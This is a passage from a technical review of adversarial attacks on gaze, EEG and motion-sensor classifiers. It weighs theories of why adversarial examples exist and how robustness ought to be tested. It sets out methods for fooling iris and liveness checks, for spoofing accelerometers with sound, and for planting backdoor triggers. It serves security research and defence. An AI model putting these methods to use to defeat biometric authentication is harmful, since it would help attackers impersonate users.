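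In *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Mingjie Xu and colleagues attacked four such networks with a version of BIM, aiming to make each network output a gaze 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to one side. The table gives the average angle between the network's output and this target, so a small angle means a successful attack. The 8/255 column covers one group of test photographs, and the 64/255 column covers all of them.

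| Network | Input | Budget 8/255 | Budget 64/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Face | face | 1.0° | 0.60° |
| RT-GENE | both eyes | 7.0° | 1.8° |
| Gaze-Net | one eye | 40.2° | 0.64° |
| CA-Net | face and both eyes | 39.4° | about 37° |

The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255 was enough to make Full-Face output almost exactly the gaze direction the attacker wanted. Attacks on Gaze-Net worked only at larger budgets, where people can often see the perturbations.

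Xu and colleagues describe CA-Net as robust, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that the attack didn't bring its gaze estimates to the target. The attack still seems to have ruined those estimates. The targets were about 60 degrees from where people were really looking, so an estimate 37 degrees from the target was at least 23 degrees from the truth. They also attacked CA-Net's face and eye inputs separately, which is probably weaker than optimising them together.

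On Full-Face, the attack brought the gaze estimate within 1.05 degrees of the target by changing only the parts of the face outside the eyes, nose and mouth, with a perturbation budget of 32/255.

An attacker cannot easily apply a pixel pattern to a living face, so Xu and colleagues also computed a round patch that covers the same spot in every photograph. With the patch, Full-Face's predictions were an average of 10.13 degrees from the target. Making the patch smoother raised this average to 18 and then 38 degrees. They added the patch digitally and warned that a printed one might be less effective, partly because printed colours differ from those on a screen.

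The defence was a form of adversarial training that needs less computation than the standard form. The table gives the average error relative to the true gaze direction under an attack with a budget of 16/255.

| Network | Undefended | Defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Face | 60.6° | 50.7° |
| Gaze-Net | 34.5° | 24.8° |
| RT-GENE | 58.1° | 48.0° |
| RT-GENE, augmented training data | 57.7° | 24.5° |

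An estimate that is wrong by 25 degrees is useless for most purposes, although Xu and colleagues call the defence effective. The defence also seems to have made both RT-GENE networks less accurate on ordinary photographs, where their errors rose from about 10 and 11 degrees to 14 and 16.

Other software recognises people from photographs of the eye region. *ABRobOcular*, a benchmark of attacks on such systems, reports that white-box attacks succeeded about 40% to 50% of the time on average, and that the black-box attack Monocle Blending succeeded between 44.89% and 99.58% of the time. A defence called Strip Augmentation cut the success of patch attacks by 75% to 97% and of white-box attacks such as BIM by up to 92%. These are standard attacks, so the defence may not work as well against an attack designed to defeat it.

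### Swapping the iris

In *Swap It Like Its Hot*, Narkar and David-John (2024) altered the camera image to mislead a downstream gaze classifier. Some headsets unlock by recognising the user's iris. A second check, called liveness detection, guards against printed irises by testing whether the gaze signal comes from a real eye. An earlier detector recognised irises printed on eye patches with 98% accuracy, because a patch covers most of the eye and spoils the gaze signal.

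The IrisSwap attack keeps the attacker's own eye movements. It finds the iris in each camera frame and replaces its pattern with the victim's, adjusted to the shape of the attacker's iris. The attacker needs an image of the victim's iris and software that can edit the camera frames.

| | Recorded images | Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris check accepted the attacker as the victim | 77% | 72% |
| Liveness check accepted the gaze as real | 59% | 55% |
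| Gaze error without the swap | 0.56° | 1.91° |
| Gaze error with the swap | 1.39° | 3.56° |

Narkar and David-John report a success rate of up to 58% against liveness detection. But an attacker must also pass a second check, and they do not report how often attacks passed both. If the two results were independent, about 45% of attacks would pass both checks on recorded images and about 40% would do so live.

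The liveness detector also had few samples to work from. The live swap slowed the tracker to as few as three samples a second, so Narkar and David-John reduced all the data to that rate. A saccade lasts about 50 milliseconds and can fall entirely between two such samples. The earlier detector used data from a tracker that takes 1,000 samples a second, and a detector with more detailed data might catch the swap more often. However, Narkar and David-John expect a more efficient version of the attack to disturb the gaze signal less and succeed more often.

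IrisSwap is good evidence that an altered image can pass through a working gaze estimator and mislead a classifier that uses its output. It is not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because nobody computed the change to fool the liveness detector.

### Attacks at the eye

Changing the light is probably the simplest attack on a gaze classifier. Pupils shrink in bright light, so a lamp could alter the four pupil features of the reading classifier. Makowski, Jäger and colleagues note in *Biometric Identification and Presentation-Attack Detection using Micro- and Macro-Movements of the Eyes* (2020) that other researchers had already shown that attackers can spoof pupil size.

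Eye movements are much harder to fake. Makowski and colleagues point out that people cannot imitate someone else's pattern of drift, tremor and tiny saccades. They instead consider replay attacks, such as one in which a mechanical copy of the victim's eye repeats recorded movements.

Their defence shows the user five dots at random positions and gives the network those positions along with the gaze, so a recording made with other dots does not match. They recorded 150 people four times each and trained the network on imitated replays, which they made by pairing real recordings with the wrong dots. They report that the network detects replays reliably. An attacker who also computed a perturbation to hide the mismatch would be a harder test.

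A physical object on the face can mislead a gaze estimator if the attacker has tampered with its training. In *SecureGaze*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to report a gaze straight ahead whenever a white square appeared on the face. Four people then looked at the corners of a monitor, with and without a piece of white tape on their faces. The network's estimates were on average less than two degrees from straight ahead with the tape, and 10 to 19 degrees without it. This is a backdoor attack, so the result does not show whether a patch would fool a network that nobody had tampered with.

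Printed patches and stickers that fool image classifiers are an imperfect model for attacks on gaze. An attacker can design a sticker in advance, and its pattern stays the same in every photograph, but an eye moves several times a second, partly without the person's control. To reproduce a PGD perturbation at the eye, an attacker would have to shift the measured position by a chosen amount at every sample.

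The tracker also changes the signal on the way to the classifier. For example, it may reduce noise by averaging each position with the two before it and the two after it. In the middle of a long fixation, the shift of 0.11 that erased a fixation in the earlier example would then become a shift of 0.022 across five samples, and the fixation would still be detected. Calibration can cancel a constant shift that was already present when the user calibrated the tracker. An attack therefore has to account for filtering and calibration, and work despite noise that differs each time.

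### Sound, radio and radar

Sound can alter the readings of motion sensors. An accelerometer in a phone or wristband measures the movement of a tiny mass on springs, and sound of the right pitch makes the mass vibrate. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), model the resulting signal as

$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A\cos(2\pi F t + \phi)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the true acceleration, and the second term is the vibration from a sound of frequency $F$. The sensor's electronics should remove this term, but often do not. Among 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, sound could make 75% give false fluctuating readings and 65% give false constant ones. Trippel and colleagues used a cheap speaker to make a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour.

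A steady tone gives an attacker much less control than PGD does. In the activity recordings that Sah and Ghasemzadeh used, a 2.56-second window holds 128 readings for each direction of movement, and PGD can change each reading separately. With a tone, the attacker can choose only its strength, pitch and starting point. Varying the sound over time gives more control, but *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) listed precise or lasting control of motion sensors in all three directions as an open question.

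Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, report that such fine control is still difficult in practice, partly because the sensor sits inside the device. They used sound to disturb the motion sensors of a HoloLens 2 headset and interfere with what its user could do. In a simulation with open-source position-tracking software, a constant false acceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared made the final position estimate wrong by about 1.1 metres after a walk of about four metres. Larger errors made the software reset the position to its starting point, because the motion sensor data no longer matched the camera data.

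Headsets use these sensors to measure head rotation, which is part of the input to Kundu and colleagues' cybersickness networks. Sound might therefore alter the input to those networks too, but Huang and colleagues attacked position tracking rather than a classifier.

In their January 2026 survey, Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that researchers have validated physical attacks on Wi-Fi and radar sensing, but that no peer-reviewed study has tested adversarial attacks on wearable motion sensors with real hardware. The 2017 Fitbit attack does not contradict this, since it produced false steps and did not aim a computed perturbation at an activity classifier. But it did change the output of a wearable motion sensor, so the survey's broader claim that physical attacks on these sensors "remain entirely unvalidated" is wrong if taken literally.

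The Wi-Fi evidence is closer to a physical adversarial example. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes WiAdv as the first study of physical adversarial attacks on Wi-Fi gesture recognition. According to Kurniawan and colleagues, WiAdv succeeded more than 70% of the time in laboratory tests with radio equipment, and another attack misled activity recognition 90.47% of the time. Wi-Fi sensing software cleans the signal with steps that have no usable gradient, much like the fixation rule for gaze. WiAdv bypassed these steps, so the lack of a usable gradient does not rule out a physical attack.

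Kurniawan and colleagues report success rates of 91% to 97% for MetaWave, an attack that uses reflective tags to falsify a radar's measurements of distance, angle and speed. This is strong evidence that an attacker can alter the real signal, but it does not show that a classifier would mistake one human activity for another.

Physical tests are still rare. The survey places only 17 of its 127 papers at the two levels that involve real hardware. These counts are rough, because the four levels add up to 127 papers even though 15 are about defences.

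The EEG backdoor attack by Meng and colleagues, described in the survey, uses narrow, regularly repeated pulses as its trigger. These pulses are probably easier to add during a recording than an FGSM perturbation, which needs a specific value for every electrode at every moment. But the attack also requires altered training data. The survey's comparison of physical threats doesn't cover brain or heart recordings.

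### Altering one's own gaze for privacy

The wearer of an eye tracker may also want to alter the signal. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) reports that software could identify people from their gaze in immersive environments up to 85% of the time. A headset can perturb the gaze stream before other software receives it, so the wearer does not have to break in as an outside attacker would.

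*Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on the reading recordings that Hagestedt and colleagues later used. Adding noise to the gaze features prevented one classifier from re-identifying the readers, but another could still detect the type of document they were reading.

In *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, Aziz and Komogortsev (2025) altered the gaze signal itself. Their network compresses a short stretch of gaze into 32 numbers, adds random noise to them, and rebuilds the signal from the result. The table shows how often an identification network picked the right person out of 105.

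| Protection | Correct identifications |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.9% |
| Compression only | 34.3% |
| Compression and moderate noise | 14.3% |
| Compression and strong noise | 10.5% |
| Random guessing | 1.0% |

Aziz and Komogortsev retrained the identification network on the protected data at each level. This is a stronger test than fooling a fixed network, because retraining can help a network resist perturbations, as adversarial training does. The protection that remained after retraining therefore probably comes from information the method removed from the signal.

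Even at the strongest setting, positions moved by about one degree, which is within the usual error of many commercial trackers. A perturbation budget based on tracker error can therefore be large enough to hide who someone is. The protected signal was still useful for predicting where the person would look 60 milliseconds later, with an average error of 1.41 degrees, compared with 1.82 for the original. However, small fixations and brief saccades became harder to distinguish, which could matter for a reading classifier.

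The method changes positions but not timing, and Aziz and Komogortsev suggest that timing may explain why some people remained identifiable. Other data can also expose a user. *GAZEleak* (2026) cites another study by the same two researchers, in which gaze, head and hand movements together identified headset users even though each was protected separately. In the *GAZEleak* attack, an attacker films a headset user's head movements with an ordinary camera and infers their passcode, so altering the gaze stream would not prevent it.

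## Which features of sensor data could make image findings fail?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples arise from how classifiers work or from how the data are distributed. Gaze, EEG and accelerometer recordings often go into the same kinds of network as images, so the image findings should carry over if the network is the cause, but may not if the data are.

### Many small changes that add up

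Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave too much like linear models, in which many small input changes can add up to a large change in output. In a linear classifier with $d$ inputs and equal-sized weights, an attacker's changes shift the output in proportion to $d$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their shift grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, and the attacker's shift is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large.

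| Input | Number of values, d | √d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |
| EEG trial | 22,000 | 148 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55 |
| 45 seconds of gaze, two coordinates at 30 Hz | 2,700 | 52 |
| Summary features of the same gaze | 54 | 7 |

By this measure, raw gaze gives an attacker about the same advantage as a CIFAR-10 image, so the linear explanation gives no reason to expect raw gaze to be safer. With the 54 features, the attacker has to make a larger change relative to the noise. This fits the large perturbations Hagestedt and colleagues used, though a stronger attack might have needed smaller ones.

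The explanation also implies that random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with added noise, it misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, compared with 18% after adversarial training.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the main assumption of the linear explanation. Many networks divide their inputs into small regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation is right, an image and its FGSM example should lie in the same region. In the paper's tests, they did not, and the networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises the further objection that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples.

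A network's slope can stay fairly steady across many regions, so the rough prediction may hold despite the first objection. Some results on signals are harder to reconcile with the prediction. On the GunPoint hand movements, for example, the one-step attack barely affected a convolutional network, while the iterative attack changed nearly all of its classifications. If that network had been close to linear, the one-step attack would have worked nearly as well.

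### Input dimension

In most common feedforward networks before training, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, rather than $d$ as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved this, almost regardless of architecture, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Developers usually start training with random weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the score the same size however many inputs there are. Random noise then shifts the score by about $\epsilon$ at any input length, while the worst-case change shifts it by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The proof does not cover residual networks or recurrent networks like those that estimate cybersickness.

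Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the effect persists after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, copying neighbouring pixels to fill the space. The enlargement added no information and the networks classified the images just as accurately, but vulnerability still grew with $\sqrt{d}$. Strong enough adversarial training removed this growth. The attacks in this experiment changed pixels by only 0.08% of their range, so the near-linear behaviour may not extend to the usual limit of 3%.

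Upsampling could also make gaze classifiers more vulnerable. If software raises a recording from 30 Hz to 120 Hz by repeating each sample four times, the number of input values $d$ rises from 2,700 to 10,800 and $\sqrt{d}$ doubles. A classifier that gave each copy a quarter of the original weight would be no more vulnerable. But random starting weights shrink only by half, so the four copies together shift the output twice as much as the original sample did. This extra vulnerability comes from the network's weights, so adversarial training should be able to remove it easily.

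Recent work supports a link between input dimension and adversarial vulnerability. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples became easier to construct as input dimension rose, in both standard and more robust networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies convolutional networks with random weights, so training data cannot explain their adversarial examples.

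### Correlated samples

The number of values in a signal is misleading because neighbouring samples resemble each other. To flip a prediction, an attacker has to shift the classifier's score by a lot compared with how much it varies between ordinary recordings, and that variation depends on which patterns the classifier uses.

Suppose each value in the gaze window has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with the value before it, and that the correlation falls steadily as values get further apart. One classifier gives all values the same weight, so it responds to slow changes in position. Another alternates between positive and negative weights, so it responds to differences between neighbouring samples. The table shows how far an attack with a budget of 0.1 can shift each classifier's score, in multiples of that score's natural standard deviation.

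| Samples | Classifier | Largest shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | either | 5.2 |
| Correlated | slow changes | 0.8 |
| Correlated | differences between neighbours | 32 |

The attacker can add the same amount to the score in every row. Correlation makes the slow score vary more in ordinary recordings and the fast score vary much less, so the same attack is weak against the slow classifier and overwhelming against the fast one. The slow classifier is about as vulnerable as one with 69 independent inputs, and the fast classifier is about as vulnerable as one with 105,000.

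Networks that identify people by their gaze may be closer to the fast case, since they often take eye velocity as input. The reading classifier's fixation features mostly reflect slower behaviour. Dependence over time could therefore make the first image finding, that tiny perturbations are enough to fool a classifier, either weaker or stronger on gaze. This prediction comes from a calculation for linear models, and no experiment has tested it on gaze.

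### Concentration of measure

The explanations so far concern the classifier, but *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) examines what is true of every possible classifier. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that covers half of it. A classifier that divides the sphere between two classes therefore leaves most points near the boundary.

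They proved that if a class gets at most half of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, a random member of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a distance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\epsilon^2\right)$$

Here $V$ is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. If $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $V$ = 1, fewer than one point in a million is safe with 2,700 dimensions, but the guarantee covers only 52% of points with 54 dimensions.

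Real signals are not spread evenly over the sphere. If all the recordings in a class are spread evenly within a millionth of it, $V$ is a million and the guarantee for 2,700 dimensions falls to 14%. If they occupy a tenth of that share, the guarantee disappears. Gaze recordings probably occupy a far smaller share than that, because dozens of values may be nearly the same during a fixation. The theorem therefore does not show that gaze classifiers must be vulnerable.

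Shafahi and colleagues similarly showed, using enlarged handwritten digits, that copying pixels does not change the fundamental limit on robustness if the L2 budget grows in line with the image. They also compared digits of 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 values. The photographs were much easier to attack, even after adversarial training, and they attribute this to the photographs being more complex. If they are right, a simple signal could be easier to defend than a complex one of the same length.

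Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small part of the input space. The classes also have to be far enough apart. Belkhouja and colleagues found accelerometer recordings of different activities that were close together, which suggests that some signals fail this condition when the perturbation budget is large.

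Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that attacks are especially easy to find when the data occupy few of the available dimensions. For example, eyes do not zigzag at every sample, so a network does not learn from its training data how to respond to a gaze signal that does. This cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have also found adversarial examples among realistic images, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out.

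*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from image datasets and concluded that it is not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. The 2026 study of input dimension found that real data violate key assumptions of the geometric theories, even though vulnerability rises with dimension as they predict. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that vulnerability depends on the dimension of the set of inputs that the network itself assigns to one class. It is unknown whether this holds for signal classifiers.

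### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to patterns that really do help with classification. With two classes labelled $y$ = +1 and −1, they call a feature $f$ useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some $\rho$ above zero, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

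$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma$ above zero. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" began with adversarial examples, such as a picture of a dog perturbed so that a network classified it as a cat. The researchers labelled such pictures "cat" and trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images. The new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that real cats share, although people could not see them.

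A gaze signal could contain such features too. Suppose each of the 2,700 values is higher by 0.05 on average in one class and lower by 0.05 in the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single value identifies the class only 52% of the time, but the sum of all the values identifies it 99.5% of the time. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.1 toward the other class, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, reduces the sum's accuracy to 0.5%. With 54 values, the sum would be right only 64% of the time on clean data, so a classifier would gain much less accuracy by relying on it.

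Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that fragile features explain only some adversarial examples. They made examples against one CIFAR-10 network and measured how much these changed the combined output of four others, which differed only in their random starting weights. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples had little effect on the other networks, which suggests that they relied on quirks of the first one. At 8/255, almost none had so little effect. Small-budget attacks on signals may therefore transfer poorly even between networks that have learned the same features.

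### Which predictions have evidence behind them?

Output type and vocabulary strongly affected transfer between speech recognisers, but they are features of the task. The table lists features of the sensor data and the models researchers use with it.

| Feature | Image finding at risk | Expected difference on signals | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few people, who differ greatly | Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy | Smaller loss or a gain, but less protection for new people | EEG experiments for the first part, argument for the second |
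| Noise close to the useful signal | Adversarial training and certificates protect | Less protection at budgets that cover sensor error | Indirect evidence from gaze |
| Dependence over time | Tiny perturbations suffice | Larger or smaller effect, depending on the classifier | Calculation |
| Missing samples | Certificates cover small changes | Certificates miss important changes | Argument |
| Hard thresholds | Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | Both may fail and make the classifier look robust | Evidence from other signals, argument for gaze |
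| Trees and kernels | Examples fool other models | Less transfer | Mixed evidence |

### Few people

EEG work on session alignment has shown that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce, but its protection against attacks may be less reliable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* cites earlier work which found that robust training can need many more examples than ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, image networks became less sensitive to small changes in their training images but more sensitive to small changes in test images.

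For signals, the number of people may matter more than the number of recordings. Cutting one reader's session into a hundred windows adds little information about how other readers move their eyes. A network trained on 20 readers could therefore resist attacks on their recordings but fail on a new reader's. Researchers could check this by measuring robust accuracy separately for people in and outside the training set.

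Larger gaze datasets exist. Raju, Friedman and colleagues (2024) used two public ones, with 322 and 407 people, in *Temporal Persistence and Intercorrelation of Embeddings*. Lohr, Proulx and colleagues (2025) had recordings from 8,849 people for *Gaze Authentication*, but that dataset is private.

### Noise and smoothing

The information that identifies people in gaze data is close in size to the noise of a headset's eye tracker. When Lohr and colleagues used better gaze-estimation software, the typical jump between successive samples fell from 0.32 to 0.20 degrees. For uncalibrated gaze, the equal error rate (the error rate when a system is set to reject genuine users as often as it accepts impostors) fell from 7.6% to 5.8%. When Raju and colleagues added random noise to recordings, the error rate rose roughly in line with the loss of precision.

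A perturbation budget large enough to cover sensor error may also cover the differences that the task depends on. Adversarial training would then teach the network to ignore those differences, and the noise that certified smoothing adds would hide them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, give another reason to expect trouble with noisy signals. For a simple artificial dataset, they proved an upper limit on the average distance from a data point to the nearest error. This limit shrinks as the classifier's error rate on clean data rises. If real signals behave the same way, noise that makes a task harder would also make attacks easier.

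A moving average is the obvious way to remove fast perturbations. Averaging three samples shrinks a change that alternates between up and down to a third of its size, while a slow drift passes almost unchanged. This can protect against attackers who don't account for it, but it may also remove useful parts of the gaze signal. *A Score-level Fusion Method for Eye Movement Biometrics* (2016) states that ordinary eye movements contain high frequencies, especially during saccades.

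Lohr and colleagues tested a three-sample moving average on gaze recorded 72 times a second. They also varied the calibration, a personal adjustment that turns the tracker's raw estimate into a gaze direction. In one condition, genuine users kept the calibration they had enrolled with. In the other, the system used a calibration made with targets at 75 centimetres instead of two metres. The table gives the equal error rates.

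| Training calibration and software | Same calibration: no filter, filter | Changed calibration: no filter, filter | Uncalibrated gaze, no filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both distances, newer | 4.51%, 5.45% | 6.04%, 5.73% | 5.75% |
| Both distances, older | 5.05%, 8.19% | 11.12%, 8.45% | 7.64% |
| One distance, newer | 2.79%, 5.61% | 28.25%, 5.95% | 5.74% |
| One distance, older | 3.28%, 8.21% | 33.68%, 8.52% | 7.68% |

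Lohr and colleagues conclude that the filter slightly reduces performance in general. With the same calibration, it raised the error rate by 0.9 to 4.9 points. Smoothing that removes a perturbation may therefore also remove information that identifies the user. With a changed calibration, the filter usually helped, sometimes enormously, and they could not explain why.

In all eight tests with the filter (last column), the error rate was within 0.9 points of the rate for uncalibrated gaze. But smoothing should not erase the effect of the calibration, because the calibration is linear and smoothing before or after it gives the same result. The filtered and unfiltered data may have differed in some other way, which would make the comparison weak evidence about smoothing.

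Raju and colleagues provide better evidence that heavy smoothing hurts performance. They filtered out high frequencies, lowered the sampling rate, and retrained the network each time. On recordings from a research tracker, performance dropped little down to 100 samples a second but markedly below that. On headset recordings, the drop began nearer 50. A signal with 50 samples a second cannot represent frequencies above 25 Hz, so the networks seem to use information around or below that frequency. At 72 samples a second, a three-sample average halves the amplitude of a 15 Hz movement and removes a 24 Hz one. The test groups had only 59 and 60 people, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

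The calibration results also show how a feature can be useful but fragile. When Lohr and colleagues gave a network both calibrated and uncalibrated gaze, their best error rate was 0.01%. The same setup's error rate rose to 36.63% when the calibration changed. The network had probably learned to recognise each person's calibration, which identifies a user almost perfectly until someone recalibrates the device. Nobody chose this change to fool the network, but an attacker might be able to exploit the same weakness.

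### Missing samples and hard thresholds

Eye trackers often lose track of the eye during blinks, and photographs have no close equivalent. The software that Raju and colleagues used marks these samples as missing, along with any whose horizontal gaze position is more than 23.3 degrees from the centre. It then computes velocity from seven samples at a time, scales the data so that the average is zero, and replaces missing velocities with zero.

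If an attacker moves one sample from 23.2 to 23.4 degrees, the sample becomes missing and up to seven velocities turn into zeros. During a saccade, the network may then receive several average velocities in place of a fast movement. A certificate for the network's velocity input would not cover such a large change, even though the gaze position moved by only 0.2 degrees. The newer software in the study by Lohr and colleagues outputs a gaze estimate even when the eye is closed, which would remove some opportunities for this attack.

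The fixation rule is another hard threshold, and moving gaze samples slightly within its circle changes almost nothing. An attacker should therefore do better by moving a few samples far than by moving all of them slightly, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts.

A threshold also hides the gradient, so FGSM and PGD may both fail, with no difference between them. Such a failure would not show that a gaze classifier is safe, because attacks on some forecasting models and on Wi-Fi sensing worked despite hidden gradients.

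### Trees and kernels

Gaze researchers long preferred SVMs and random forests, which behave differently from neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a related model, a shallow network of radial basis functions (RBFs), each of which responds strongly only near one point. On handwritten digits, FGSM raised the RBF network's error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary network. The RBF network's average confidence on clean digits was 60.6%.

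Errors also transferred less to the RBF network. On digits that an ordinary network misclassified, the RBF network gave the same wrong answer 16.0% of the time, while a linear classifier did so 54.6% of the time. Part of this gap arose because the two models made different numbers of errors. Counting only the digits that each model also misclassified, the RBF network gave the ordinary network's answer 54.3% of the time and the linear classifier 84.6%.

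The gaze results suggest that kernels give little protection in practice. Hagestedt and colleagues attacked an SVM built from similar functions, and FGSM still reduced its accuracy to below chance. The functions may have been too broad to help. If the reported distances are on the scale that the SVM used, a stored example keeps a third of its full influence at the average distance between two samples. Such a model changes gradually over a perturbation of typical size, much like a linear model.

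Low confidence would help only if the software could decline to answer, but the reading classifier always names a document type. Shafahi and colleagues note that even with a "don't know" class, an attacker could push inputs into it and make the system useless.

A change to the input affects a decision tree's output only if it crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so many small perturbations may not affect a single tree. A random forest combines trees with different thresholds, and a small change can cross some of them. The forest in the gaze experiment withstood examples made for the SVM better than the SVM did, but attacking the forest directly might have lowered its accuracy further.

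## How should a gaze classifier be tested?

A good test must show whether an attack failed because the gaze classifier is robust or because the attack was poorly suited to it.

The tester should first state which parts of the system the attacker can access and what the attacker wants to achieve. For comparison with image results, the best choice is a white-box, untargeted attack on the gaze stream, because pixel attacks also change the raw input before the software computes anything from it. A system that unlocks a headset instead needs a targeted test, in which an impostor tries to pass as a particular user.

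### Gradient masking

A model with gradient masking has no gradients an attacker can use, but adversarial examples still exist for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

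"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists three reasons a gradient may fail to guide an attack: steps without a usable derivative, randomness, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The first applies to fixation detectors and random forests because their hard thresholds make the gradient zero almost everywhere, even though nobody designed either as a defence.

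Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real classifier to get its answer, but computes the gradient as if the hard step were smooth. For the fixation rule, a smooth stand-in could give a sample at distance $d$ from the centre of the circle a membership of

$$m(d) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp((d - 0.05)/0.01)}$$

The real rule treats samples at distances of 0.03 and 0.04 identically. The stand-in gives them memberships of 0.88 and 0.73, so PGD can find the direction that leads out of the circle. Athalye and colleagues found that some attacks became much weaker or useless when the stand-in was used to compute the classifier's output as well as the gradient.

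An attacker can target a random forest with a method that needs only the predicted class, such as HopSkipJump, which Hagestedt and colleagues mention but report no results for. Someone who has the trees can also read their thresholds and search for the ones that take the smallest changes to cross.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. Some have already appeared in experiments on signals.

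| Warning sign | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | FGSM beat the ten-step attack on an LSTM that classified household electricity data |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | SimBA beat PGD on the forecasting model TimeMoE |
| An attack without a size limit sometimes fails | The first tests of a speech detector, described below |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No example yet, but random changes to raw gaze could reveal it |
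| A larger budget does not increase success | A one-step targeted attack on activity signals worked less well at large budgets |

A model without any of these signs can still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights. The defence had passed all five checks. On 100 ImageNet classes, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without the noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding such averaging to the checks. Tests of gaze software that adds noise for privacy would need this averaging too.

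### Strengthening the attack

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used existing techniques to break or weaken 13 defences. The designers had already tested nearly all of these defences with adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks used an unsuitable loss, left out part of the defence, or stopped too early.

One of the defences, a group of networks trained to be diverse, had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack cut it to zero. A gaze test that stopped at ten PGD steps could overstate robustness just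 as badly.

Tramèr and colleagues also designed the attack that always fooled the speech detector based on partial transcripts. They became suspicious because the detector's designers had tried an attack that sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. The detector added almost no protection, since their attack needed a median change of 46 units on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser.

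Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. This limits what any standard package can establish, including the one that Kurniawan and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Their T-AutoAttack adapts the four attacks in AutoAttack to sequences:

- The two PGD variants must produce smooth perturbations.
- The search for the nearest class boundary measures distance with DTW.
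- The random search changes short stretches of the signal.

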